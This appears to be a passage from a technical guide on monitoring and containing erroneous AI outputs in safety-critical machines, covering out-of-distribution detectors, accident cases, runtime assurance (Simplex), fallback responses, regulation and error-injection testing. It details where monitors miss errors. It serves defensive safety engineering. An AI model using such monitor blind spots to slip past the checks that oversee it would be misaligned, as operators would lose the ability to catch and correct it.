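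The domain monitor takes the aircraft's position and attitude from other instruments. It rejects images taken from more than 3 nautical miles away, for example, or with more than 10° of roll. The unusual-input monitor measures four properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images. The output monitor compares the model's activations with those that produced its correct detections in training.

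The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways, and the model made an error on 20 per cent of these images. The *likelihood ratio* in the last column is the share of wrong outputs that a monitor rejects, divided by the share of correct outputs that it rejects.

| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 23% | 20% | 1.1 |
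| Unusual input | 20% | 19% | 1.1 |
| Output (activations) | 20% | 8% | 2.4 |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 1.2 |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have a ratio of 1. The unusual-input monitor was barely better. Its alarm raised the chance that the output was wrong from 20 to only 21 per cent, while an alarm from the output monitor raised it to 38 per cent.

The results changed when the researchers corrupted the images. With heavy noise, the model was wrong on 82 per cent of images. The unusual-input monitor caught all of these errors, while the output monitor caught only 6 per cent. Unusual-input monitors are therefore useful against severe disturbances, such as a failing camera. These disturbances can also mislead a monitor that relies on the model's own activations.

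The results for medium fog show why the three questions need separate answers. The model was still right on 74 per cent of the foggy images, but the unusual-input monitor rejected 79 per cent of those correct outputs, which is poor error detection. However, it was right to reject the images because the system's stated domain excludes fog. The domain monitor could not reject them because the dataset contained no weather information.

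### Why unusual inputs are a poor guide to errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, simulated a perfect detector of unusual images and asked how many errors it would catch. One of their image classifiers correctly classified 93.7 per cent of ordinary images and 80.4 per cent of brightened ones. Given 1,000 of each, a detector that rejected exactly the brightened images would discard 804 correct outputs to catch 196 errors, and would miss the 63 errors on ordinary images, about a quarter of all errors.

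The perfect detector does best on kinds of object that the classifier never learned, because the classifier is always wrong about them. Even there, the detector missed more than 7 per cent of all errors in most tests, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar kinds of object.

Real detectors often cannot even tell which inputs are unusual. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to what classifiers learn. A model trained to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other, because it never needed features that distinguish animals from aircraft. In one test, a model was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then shown dogs. A detector that measured distances between activations scored the dogs as more unusual than familiar images in only 54 per cent of comparisons, where guessing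 would achieve 50. Uncertainty is no better a guide in principle, since the cat-and-dog model can be unsure about a blurred cat and sure about an aeroplane.

Two 2026 studies extend this result to numerical predictions. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on neural networks that predict the properties of materials, in 264 combinations of data and model. Every detector that had no examples of unusual materials had a median result within one percentage point of guessing. Detectors trained with such examples were nearly perfect in several settings, so the activations sometimes contained the information needed, but a designer rarely has examples of events that have not happened yet. In 111 of the 264 settings, the network's average error was no larger on unusual materials than on familiar ones, so even a perfect detector would not have given a useful warning.

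In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict cancer survival from CT scans, then tested them on scans made with other scanner settings, such as slices 2.5 instead of 2 millimetres thick. The predictions generally became less accurate, so a warning would have been useful. But several detectors designed for classifiers scored between 41 and 49 per cent on average, which means that more often than not they rated the familiar scan as more suspicious than the unfamiliar one.

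Robotics researchers have started to use the outcome of a run to define what a detector should catch. *EqC* (2026) labels a run as a failure only if the robot fails its task, because an adaptable robot may cope with a new scene but drop an object in a familiar one. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines two warning signs, a series of unusual observations and high uncertainty about the next action. Its method needs only a few successful runs for calibration.

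*Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) proves that a monitor that checks a model's predicted future can also miss large errors when the model underestimates the effect of a changed command. Suppose a robot pushes a cup much harder than in any demonstration, and its model predicts the usual small slide. The predicted scene looks familiar, so the monitor raises no alarm, and the cup falls off the table.

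An unusual input is therefore a reason to look for more evidence. On its own, it rarely justifies calling the output false.

### Four true readings that a rule held back

On 28 March 1979, a stuck valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania let cooling water escape from a reactor until the water level fell below the top of the core. Temperature sensors above the core normally read about 600°F (315°C), and the plant's computer printed question marks for any value over 700°F (371°C). Technicians measured the sensors' voltages directly and got some readings above 2,000°F and others near 200°F. According to the presidential commission on the accident, the engineer responsible for the instruments did not trust the low readings, so he discounted the high ones as well. But the core was overheating, and about half of it melted.

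The rule that hid the temperatures was only a printing range chosen for normal operation. Water cannot be liquid above 374°C at any pressure, so a true reading above that range almost certainly meant that the sensor was surrounded by steam. Staff could have checked the reading against the radiation alarms and the temperature in the pipes leaving the reactor, which was also too high for liquid water. Much of the damage had already happened when the technicians took their readings, but the plant did not regain stable cooling until that evening.

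NASA's processing software flagged satellite ozone readings below 180 Dobson units (the standard unit for the amount of ozone overhead) because nobody had reliably measured such low values before. In October 1983, many readings over Antarctica fell below this limit. These readings were correct, and the ozone was low because chlorine from industrial chemicals was destroying it each spring.

NASA scientists have explained that the software kept the low ozone readings and that they noticed the cluster of flags in 1984, although a popular version of the story says the software deleted the data and NASA missed the ozone hole. They looked for confirmation from the ground station at the South Pole, which had reported about 300 units, a figure that later proved wrong. Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published first, in May 1985, using measurements from their own station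 at Halley Bay. The satellite data also suggested that the low values were real, because they formed one continuous region on successive orbits while the same instrument gave normal readings elsewhere minutes later. A failing sensor would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes of Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the wings stalled, meaning they lost much of their lift. The stall warning sounded for almost a minute, then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. All 228 people on board died.

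*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators (BEA), explains that the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid if all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, which silences the stall warning. This rule is meant to prevent spurious warnings when there is too little airflow to position the vanes that measure the angle. Here, the measured speeds had dropped because the aircraft was so deeply stalled, with an angle of attack above 40°. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speeds became valid again and the warning returned.

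Too little airflow is normal for a parked aircraft, but not for one at 35,000 feet. This aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, or roughly 100 knots, so plenty of air was moving past the vanes. A check of altitude and descent rate could have kept the warning on. That might not have saved the flight, since the crew had not responded correctly while the warning was sounding. BEA also found that other crews had tended to dismiss stall warnings in cruise as spurious.

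On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the label changed, it discarded the earlier positions it needed to predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action because false alarms had made its cars brake or swerve unnecessarily. The car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before it hit her at 39 mph.

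The hazard was real, and her movement could have shown this however the system labelled her. For several seconds, radar and lidar had both tracked something crossing the road, and a false detection rarely moves so consistently in two kinds of sensor. In an idealised calculation, braking at 7 m/s² as soon as the delay began would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. The NTSB gave the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause, and the delay was one of several weaknesses in Uber's design.

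These cases make such rules seem harmful more often than they are, because nobody investigates the many false readings they correctly remove. All four rules had a sensible purpose. The mistake was to decide based on an unusual value or a missing condition alone when other evidence was available.

### A decision procedure

1. **Separate the impossible from the unprecedented.** The monitor can reject a claim that breaks a physical limit, provided the limit applies to the current equipment and conditions. A claim that only exceeds past values goes on to the next step. The 700°F and 180-unit limits both belonged to the second kind.

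2. **Look for a reference that does not share the model's inputs.** Even an independent reference can be wrong, as the South Pole figure was, so a single disagreement should not end the search if the consequences are serious.

3. **Check whether related quantities moved together.** BEA gives a calculated example of an A330 in cruise whose airspeed probes ice up. The indicated airspeed falls from 272 to 97 knots. Because the computer derives the wind from the difference between airspeed and ground speed, a 30-knot headwind appears to become a 249-knot tailwind. A real loss of airspeed on that scale would also show up in the aircraft's measured acceleration and ground speed, unless the wind had changed just as violently.

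4. **Keep the raw value visible.** The display should show the number together with the reason for the flag. NASA's scientists could return to their flagged readings, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island saw question marks.

5. **If the answer is still uncertain, choose an action that is safe under both readings.** The worst-case test from Or does this if the states it considers include both the one in which the claim is true and the one in which it is false. The next section deals with the choice of fallback.

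The available time determines how much of this is possible. A car with a second to react can run automatic checks for the first three steps, but it cannot wait for more evidence before slowing down. A medical service can often repeat a test, and climate scientists can spend months on a doubtful reading.

### A record inflow at the waterworks

Suppose the AI has now reported 130 m³/h for ten minutes. The pump can deliver 150 m³/h, and the estimate rose slowly enough to stay within the rate limit, so a flow this high is possible, though unprecedented. The numbers below are assumed.

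The *prior odds* compare the two explanations before the operators look at further evidence. The operators have nine complete years of records. If conditions have not changed, the highest flow in ten years is equally likely to fall in any of the ten, so the chance of a new record this year is 1 in 10. In checked logs, the AI produces a false run of estimates above the old record about twice a year. The odds are therefore 2 to 0.1, or 20 to 1, in favour of a hallucination.

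The AI calculates the inflow from the pump's speed and power, so those two readings cannot confirm it. The basin's level sensor can provide a separate check because the AI does not use it as an input. With 100 m³/h flowing out, an inflow of 130 m³/h would add 5 m³ in ten minutes and raise the level in the 100 m² basin by 5 centimetres, compared with a measured rise of 4 centimetres.

If the claim is true and the measurement has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, a rise between 3 and 7 centimetres occurs in 95 per cent of cases. If the claim is false, the level should stay steady, but a sensor fault or some other disturbance might produce such a rise in 1 per cent of cases. This gives

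$$\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{false})} = \frac{1}{20} \times \frac{0.95}{0.01} = 4.75$$

The probability of the record is now 83 per cent. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the 1 per cent allowance for faults. Without it, comparing the two normal distributions at 4 centimetres would give a likelihood ratio of about 1,800 instead of 95, and the operators would be far too confident in one sensor.

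If the level had stayed within 2 centimetres of its starting value, the conclusion would have been the opposite. A reading that steady might occur in 95 per cent of cases where the claim is false but only 1 per cent where it is true, mainly when the level sensor has frozen. The odds in favour of a hallucination would rise from 20:1 to 1,900:1.

The operators can also check the pressure lost to friction in the inlet pipe, which grows roughly with the square of the flow. An increase from 100 to 130 m³/h should raise it by 69 per cent, and two gauges that the AI does not use show a rise of 65 per cent. If such a reading occurs 90 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 5 per cent of the time when it is false, its likelihood ratio is 18. The odds that the record is real then rise from 4.75 to 1 to 85.5 to 1 (4.75 × 18), a probability of nearly 99 per cent.

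Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the level sensor and the gauges do not fail together. If they share a faulty signal converter, the second reading may add almost no evidence, just as Ariane 5's backup unit added no protection.

Without the gauges, the operators would have to act at 83 per cent. If they ignored a real inflow of 130 m³/h, a basin with 40 m³ of free space would overflow in 80 minutes. If they reduced the flow by 30 m³/h because of a false estimate, the basin would slowly empty. Controlling the pump from the basin level instead of the AI's estimate avoids both outcomes, as long as a separate float switch protects against a faulty level sensor. The ten minutes spent collecting evidence used only 5 m³ of the free space.

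### Widening the limits after a confirmed event

Even after the operators confirm the record, a limit of 118 m³/h will keep flagging true reports in similar conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes how an unusual-input alarm can lead engineers to retrain the model and its detector. They may also revise the operating domain and the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe. If the event lay outside the operating domain, they need to test the system in those conditions before widening any limit, because one correct output there does not show that the next will be correct.

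The confirmation has to come from independent evidence, not just the absence of harm, because a false claim can lead to a harmless action by luck. At the prior odds above, a rule that automatically accepted every flagged claim at the waterworks would add about 20 false runs to the data for each real one. The robot monitor that updated its limit after every run had this problem and ended up missing most failures.

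Even a few errors among the "normal" examples can matter. Guérin and colleagues studied a monitor that draws a box around the activations from a model's training data and accepts anything inside it. One of their models had misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and the activations for these images often lay far from the rest, which stretched the box. Across 54 tests, leaving such images out raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68 per cent. The gain is small, but it requires only a check of the labels.

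Confirmed data can also distort a limit if one event is counted many times. At one reading a second, the ten-minute record supplies 600 nearly identical scores. If the engineers added them all to 999 calibration scores, a later claim with the same score would have a conformal p-value of 601/1,600, or 0.38, and would easily pass a 1 per cent limit. Adding the event only once would give a p-value of 2/1,001, or 0.002, so the limit would still flag the claim. Flagging it is sensible after a single confirmed case, because another report of 130 m³/h still deserves a check.

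Before changing the limit, the engineers should test the new one on past hallucinations. If the four false runs of the past two years peaked at 121, 124, 127 and 140 m³/h, a new limit of 132 would let three of them pass. The monitor should instead allow values up to 132 only when the basin level and pipe pressure support them, and keep the limit of 118 for values without that support. It would then accept a repeat of the real event but still flag the old errors, unless the level and pressure readings were wrong too.

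Limits that adjust automatically can also creep upwards. If the monitor accepts anything up to 10 per cent above the highest accepted value, its limit starts at about 130 m³/h. One accepted claim at that limit raises it to 143, and another raises it to 157, which is more than the pump can deliver. The physical limit of 150 should therefore stay fixed, and a second engineer should approve each change to the other limits and keep the old version for comparison.

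A review may also show that a limit needs to be stricter. *Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design* (Di Placido, Ferry and Deantoni, 2026) describes a small drone that was supposed to stay 200 millimetres from a wall but repeatedly hit it. In one case, its estimated distance was 210 millimetres when the true distance was 190. The recorded flights showed that the designers had wrongly treated the estimate as exact. Because the estimate can be off by 20 millimetres, the drone has to keep an estimated distance of at least 220, so the reading of 210 that the controller had accepted should now trigger a correction.

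## What the system must do after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if it changes what the system does. The change can be as small as a warning beside a number or as large as an emergency stop. Or's five decisions about a proposed action are to authorise it, modify it, block it, fall back on something else, or escalate to a person. The table below splits the last four more finely and adds responses to doubtful claims, ordered roughly from mildest to most severe.

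| Response | Conditions | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Annotate the claim | A person reads the claim before anything acts on it | The reader overlooks or distrusts the warning |
| Hold the last verified value | The quantity changes slowly, and the value has an expiry time | The value goes stale while the controller treats it as current |
| Query again with corrected inputs | The system knows what was wrong with the input and can wait | A new false answer gets past the monitor |
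| Correct the action to the nearest safe one | The state estimate is reliable, and a safe action exists | The correction starts from a false state |
| Switch to a simpler verified controller | That controller can still keep the system safe | The switch comes too late |
| Enter a safe state | Such a state exists, and the system can reach it without the failed part | Stopping is itself dangerous |
| Hand over to a person | Someone is available, and the system stays safe until they have taken over | The person is slow or misreads the situation |

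The system should choose the mildest of these responses whose conditions hold in the time left. It need not try them in turn, so a car may need to brake at once. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) add in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, that the order should favour responses that do not rely on failed components.

### The four milder responses

Annotation suits the gentamicin summary, where a doctor could read "three times daily (prescription: once daily)" and correct the dose frequency. Annotation would be useless if an infusion pump took the number directly from the summary.

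A held value needs an expiry time. If a value had an uncertainty $u$ when the monitor verified it, and the quantity can change at a rate of up to $r$, the value stays within the tolerance $\varepsilon$ for

$$t_{\max} = \frac{\varepsilon - u}{r}$$

At the waterworks, with a tolerance of 3 m³/h, an uncertainty of 1 m³/h and a maximum change of 5 m³/h per minute, the last verified inflow remains valid for 0.4 minutes, or 24 seconds. For a car that approaches an obstacle at 10 m/s, with a tolerance of 1 metre and a lidar uncertainty of 0.2 metres, a held range expires after 0.08 seconds. At 20 reports a second, that covers one missing report but not two. The car can extend this time by subtracting the distance it has travelled from the held range, so that only the obstacle's own movement counts. If the obstacle can approach at up to 4 m/s, the corrected value lasts 0.2 seconds. Gao and colleagues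 recommend a similar time limit for commands, with a "validity lease" on each planned sequence of movements. When the lease expires, the robot must check the sequence again or drop it.

Querying the model again helps if the input has changed, for example because the monitor has added a missing laboratory result or converted pounds to kilograms. Repeating the same query until an answer passes is risky. If the monitor misses 10 per cent of hallucinations and the model gives a new false answer each time, the chance that one passes within five attempts is $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41$ per cent. Limiting the system to one retry reduces this risk.

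Correcting an action means finding the permitted action closest to the one that the AI proposed. One common tool is a *control barrier function*, which limits how fast a system may approach the edge of its safe region. Suppose the AI sets a car's speed $v$, and the car must stay at least 2 metres from a stationary obstacle at distance $d$. A simple rule is

$$v \le \kappa\,(d - 2), \qquad \kappa = 0.5 \text{ per second}$$

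At 12 metres, the limit is 5 m/s. The filter cuts a command of 8 m/s to 5 m/s and leaves a command of 4 m/s unchanged. A car at 10 m/s reaches its limit at 22 metres and must then brake at 5 m/s², its maximum. At 11 m/s it would need 5.5 m/s², so no available command satisfies the rule and the system needs a stronger response. Gao and colleagues point out that such a filter also needs an up-to-date state estimate.

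### How runtime assurance works

*Runtime assurance* lets a complex controller act only while a simpler, trusted one could still take over safely. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update controllers while the system ran. It has three parts: a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. It works as follows:

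1. Before deployment, engineers determine the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe.
2. During operation, the complex controller proposes an action, and the monitor estimates the current state from references it can trust.
3. The monitor calculates the worst state that the system could reach before the next check, whatever the complex controller does.
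4. If that state is recoverable, the complex controller stays in charge until the next check. Otherwise the simple controller takes over immediately.
5. The complex controller regains control only when the system is well inside the region, so that the two do not keep alternating.

For the car, the simple controller could be a program that brakes at 5 m/s² based on the lidar range. Suppose the monitor checks every $T = 0.1$ seconds, the AI can accelerate at up to $a = 3$ m/s², and the brakes respond after $\tau = 0.3$ seconds. By the next check, the car could be travelling at $v' = v + aT$. The AI may keep control only if the distance to a stationary obstacle is at least

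$$d_{\min} = \left(vT + \tfrac12 aT^2\right) + v'\tau + \frac{v'^2}{2b} + u$$

where $b$ is the braking rate and $u$ the lidar's uncertainty of 0.2 metres. At 10 m/s this gives 1.0 + 3.1 + 10.6 + 0.2 = 14.9 metres. The ordinary stopping distance is only 13 metres, but a monitor with that limit could switch too late, because the car might cross the line just after a check and accelerate until the next one.

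*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the AI's authority to situations where the safety conditions hold. This does not involve proving that the AI is correct, so in principle a developer can retrain or replace it without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems makes the safety argument depend on the specific AI. For example, an alarm limit based on the old model's scores may not suit the new model. The distance test above avoids this particular problem because it uses nothing from the AI.

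The simple controller should also have a different design from the complex one, because copies of a component share its design errors, as Ariane 5's two identical units did. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) presents Simplex as a way to reduce such shared failures by using different algorithms or sensors. Gao and colleagues add less visible shared dependencies, such as a common power supply, processor or memory, whose failure could disable the AI and its safeguard together.

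The method reduces performance when engineers can prove only a small recoverable region, because the simple controller then takes over in many situations that the AI could have handled. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this for mobile robots by calculating the region from current conditions and choosing among several safe controllers, in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults and when the main controller was a neural network trained to imitate examples. They also note that filters which correct each action can make commands alternate rapidly between values, whereas a switch avoids this if the rule for returning control to the AI has enough margin.

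### The time budget

Take a car at 10 m/s with a stationary obstacle 20 metres ahead. It needs 10 metres to brake, so the time left to detect the obstacle, confirm it and decide is

$$\frac{20 - 10}{10} = 1.0 \text{ s}$$

Confirmation over three frames at ten frames a second takes 0.2 seconds, measured from the first frame. The table also includes the worst-case wait for that first frame and the 0.3-second delay that Kaul and colleagues assume between sensors and brakes.

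| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first frame that shows the obstacle | 0.1 s | 1 m |
| Confirm it in two more frames | 0.2 s | 2 m |
| Process the last frame, decide and apply the brakes | 0.3 s | 3 m |
| Reserve | 0.4 s | 4 m |

The reserve disappears quickly as speed rises. At 12 m/s, braking takes 14.4 metres and leaves 0.47 seconds for the same steps, which still take 0.6 seconds. The car therefore brakes 1.6 metres too late and hits the obstacle at 4 m/s, or about 14 km/h. A monitor that takes 3.75 seconds per check, like one of the language models that compared driving plans with their stated reasons, is too slow at either speed. Uber's one-second delay in Tempe would have used the entire budget at 10 m/s.

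The car can also start braking before it has confirmed the obstacle. Braking at 2 m/s² during the two confirming frames gains about 0.8 metres. If the first frame was wrong, the car has lost only 0.4 m/s, which most passengers would barely notice. The car can delay full braking until confirmation if the distance allows, but at the 14.9-metre limit it has to brake before confirming.

ISO 26262 has a formal version of this budget, the *fault-tolerant time interval*. This is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts, and detection and reaction must fit within it. In the example, a car that does nothing reaches the obstacle after 2.0 seconds. Braking from 10 m/s to a standstill also takes 2.0 seconds, but the car can come to a stop later than the 2.0-second mark because braking delays its arrival at the obstacle. The monitor's deadline is therefore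 1.0 second, the last moment at which full braking still prevents the collision.

A hallucination can also occur when every part works as designed. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise from a function's limits. The same calculation applies in both cases.

### When the response causes the harm

The Cruise car in San Francisco had already stopped, but it pulled over with a woman underneath because its software had wrongly identified a side impact.

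The car had time to wait. A stationary car in a traffic lane may be hit from behind, but it can switch on its hazard lights and wait for a few seconds. If the car had waited ten seconds, the remote staff would have been connected, and someone might have seen her legs in the camera images before it moved.

The more basic flaw was that the car chose its fallback based on the same unchecked claim that made a fallback necessary. The rule of acting safely under both readings clearly favors staying put. Staying is somewhat risky if another car has hit the side, but pulling away can kill a person underneath. Cruise's recall report stated that the car would have remained stationary with the updated software. California suspended the company's driverless permits in October 2023, about three weeks after the crash. According to Or, the state found an unreasonable risk to the public and misrepresentation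 of safety information.

Stopping is not always safe. Gao and colleagues note that a walking robot frozen in mid-stride may fall over. They also describe the three stop categories in the machinery standard IEC 60204-1. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and category 2 stops it with the power still on. Cutting the power immediately is right for a saw blade if nothing else can stop it faster, but it may make a robot arm drop a heavy load. Engineers therefore have to choose the category for each machine and load.

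Some systems have no safe state to enter. An aircraft at 35,000 feet cannot stop, and a rocket that loses its attitude data cannot wait for a repair. Ariane 5's shutdown rule made sense only if another measuring unit still worked. A system with no safe state needs a degraded mode that keeps its essential function going. The waterworks, for example, can control its pump from the basin level, whereas closing the inlet would eventually cut off the supply. Deleting a doubtful entry from a medical summary is the equivalent of a shutdown, and it could remove the record of a real allergy.

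After a successful stop, the system must still decide when to start again. Gao and colleagues distinguish between reaching a safe state, restoring the conditions for the task, and resuming it, because success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. Stopping changes the situation, so the earlier plan may no longer be valid, and the system needs fresh observations before it moves. The Cruise car set off again without establishing what was under it.

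### How fast and how well people take over

Drivers rarely respond within the one second available in the example. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 analysis of 129 studies found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, in which a car at 10 m/s travels 27 metres. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that drivers in a simulator took about 2 to 26 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent. An average is a poor basis for a safety requirement because the drivers who crash are the ones who respond slowly.

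These studies mostly measure when people start to act, not how well they drive afterwards. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable steering after automation ended. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, the car must normally give the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before it begins its own stopping manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in that time, and it must drive safely throughout.

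More time does not guarantee a correct response. On Air France 447, the stall warning sounded for almost a minute, but the crew did not recover from the stall. A staff member at the London doctors' practice had no deadline and noticed the error, but then got distracted and saved the wrong version.

Handover can work well when the machine requests help selectively and the work can wait. Gao and colleagues describe ThriftyDAgger, a method for robots to request help when a situation is unfamiliar or the task seems likely to fail. The robot gets control back when its proposed action agrees with the supervisor's and the estimated risk has fallen. In one study, ten people supervised simulated robots inserting pegs while playing a memory game. Both the robots and the people did better at their tasks than with the next-best methods, and the people intervened less. But the study was small, and the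 robots estimated the risk of failing the task, not of injuring someone. The task could also pause until the supervisor responded, which may be impossible when a pedestrian is in front of a car.

A person should take over from a system that is already safe, or that can remain safe for longer than the slowest plausible handover. The request to take over should also include the AI's claim, the evidence that contradicts it and what the system is doing in the meantime, so that the person doesn't have to work these out.

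CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend training people to check AI outputs against other sensors, such as those for temperature, vibration and voltage, or against their own senses, and to know what to do if an output is invalid.

### What guidance and law require in late 2026

The voluntary CISA guidance of 3 December 2025 is the most specific about industrial plants. It cites hallucination as one reason language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. It advises operators to set thresholds at which a plant reverts to non-AI systems, to keep traditional automation or manual control available for every process that uses AI, and to plan how to bypass or replace the AI. It also recommends logging inputs, outputs and times under an identity that distinguishes the AI from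 people and other machines.

The guidance also says operators should limit how much AI actively controls without a human in the loop, while acknowledging that problems can escalate before anyone notices. A person who has to approve each command would be too slow for processes that change within seconds. People can instead approve the limits in advance and have a verified controller enforce them.

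The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They include automatic event logs, which providers and users must normally keep for at least six months, and human oversight, with the ability to override the system or stop it safely. The systems must also be robust against errors, for which the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties:

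| AI system | Date or legal route |
|---|---|
| Safety components in water, gas, heating or electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices, if it counts as high-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Requirements will come through the EU's machinery rules |
| Cars and aircraft | Requirements come through their own EU rules |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to transfer the high-risk requirements, including those on logs and incident reports, into the machinery rules. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

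The new regulation also narrows the term "safety component". A system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system intended solely to optimise performance does not qualify. An AI sold to save pumping energy at a waterworks could fall outside the high-risk rules, even if its false inflow estimate could make a basin overflow. An operator should base the required response to an alarm on what the output can cause, whatever the system's legal category.

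Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The usual deadline is 15 days after they become aware of the incident, shortened to 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as the starting date. Article 73 is not on the list of postponed provisions, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that obligations not addressed by the amendments keep their original dates. Formally, the duty has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start only in December 2027, so it is unclear who must report before then. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the Commission's guidance as a draft after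 the amendments.

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, continuous monitoring and reporting, and a device in each vehicle that stores safety-relevant data. The binding version, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

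The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This makes the definition of a reportable event important. One such event is a failure to reach a "mitigated risk condition" (broadly, the safe state after a fallback). In an April 2026 proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the engineering association SAE points out that this does not cover a car that reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, or one that gets into a conflict on the way. The Cruise car did eventually stop, and its crash would presumably be reportable because of the injury, but a similar manoeuvre that narrowly missed someone might not be. A manufacturer can close this gap by logging every fallback and reviewing what happened during it.

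### A sample response requirement

The following requirement extends the one for the car's range report. The numbers apply at 10 m/s, and those not derived above are illustrative.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A "false" or "unknown" verdict on the range report, or no report for 0.1 s |
| First response | The AI may not accelerate, and the car brakes gently at 2 m/s² |
| Held value | The controller may use the last verified range, minus the distance travelled since, for at most 0.2 s |
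| Takeover | The verified controller takes over if the trigger lasts 0.2 s, or at once if the lidar range falls below 14.9 m |
| Verified controller | It uses only lidar and wheel speed, and keeps the car slow enough to stop within the range that the lidar can confirm, with braking of up to 5 m/s² |
| Deadline | If full braking is necessary, it starts within 0.6 s of the obstacle becoming visible to the sensors |
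| After a collision | The car stays where it is until its sensors show no person under or beside it and a remote operator has checked the images |
| Human role | The system alerts the operator at takeover, but remains safe if nobody answers |
| Return to the AI | After 10 s of "true" verdicts, with at least 5 m more than the takeover distance |
| Log for every verdict | Times of measurement and verdict, claim, reference and its uncertainty, limits in force, proposed and executed action, controller in charge, software versions |
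| Extra log for every takeover | Images from 7 s before to 7 s after, messages to the operator, the operator's actions, reason for returning control |

The rule for collisions needs an exception for places where staying put is more dangerous, such as a railway crossing, and the operator should decide when it applies. The 7-second windows follow a May 2026 proposal for the global rules, which GlobalAutoRegs also lists. In the Cruise case, a window centred on the impact would have covered the 5.8 seconds until wheel slip triggered the degraded mode.

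The log has to include the verdicts that raised no alarm, because these include the hallucinations the monitor missed. At 20 verdicts a second and 200 bytes each, the full log takes up about 14 megabytes an hour, far less than the video. It also lets an investigator establish whether the AI made a false claim, the monitor missed it, or the response came too late.

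## Testing the whole chain, with a power-grid study as the example

A definition, a monitor and a fallback can each pass their own tests and still fail when combined. A monitor might detect every false range report but take 0.8 seconds, when the car has to start braking within 0.6. A backup controller might brake correctly whenever an engineer activates it by hand, but never receive the monitor's signal on the road. Engineers test the whole chain by putting a known error into the AI's output while the full system is running and recording what the machine does.

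### How to inject an error

1. Engineers run the system where they know the true values, in a simulator or at a test site with better instruments than the system itself has.
2. They change one of the AI's claims and record which claim it was, how large the change was, and when it began and ended. This record is the *label* of the error.
3. The rest of the system uses the false claim as it would in operation, so one false claim can lead to others.
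4. The engineers repeat the calculation without the error. If a later claim was false the first time and is correct the second time, the injected error caused it.
5. They count the false claims that the monitor missed, the correct claims that it flagged and the unsafe actions that followed. They also measure the time from each error to the response and what the response cost.

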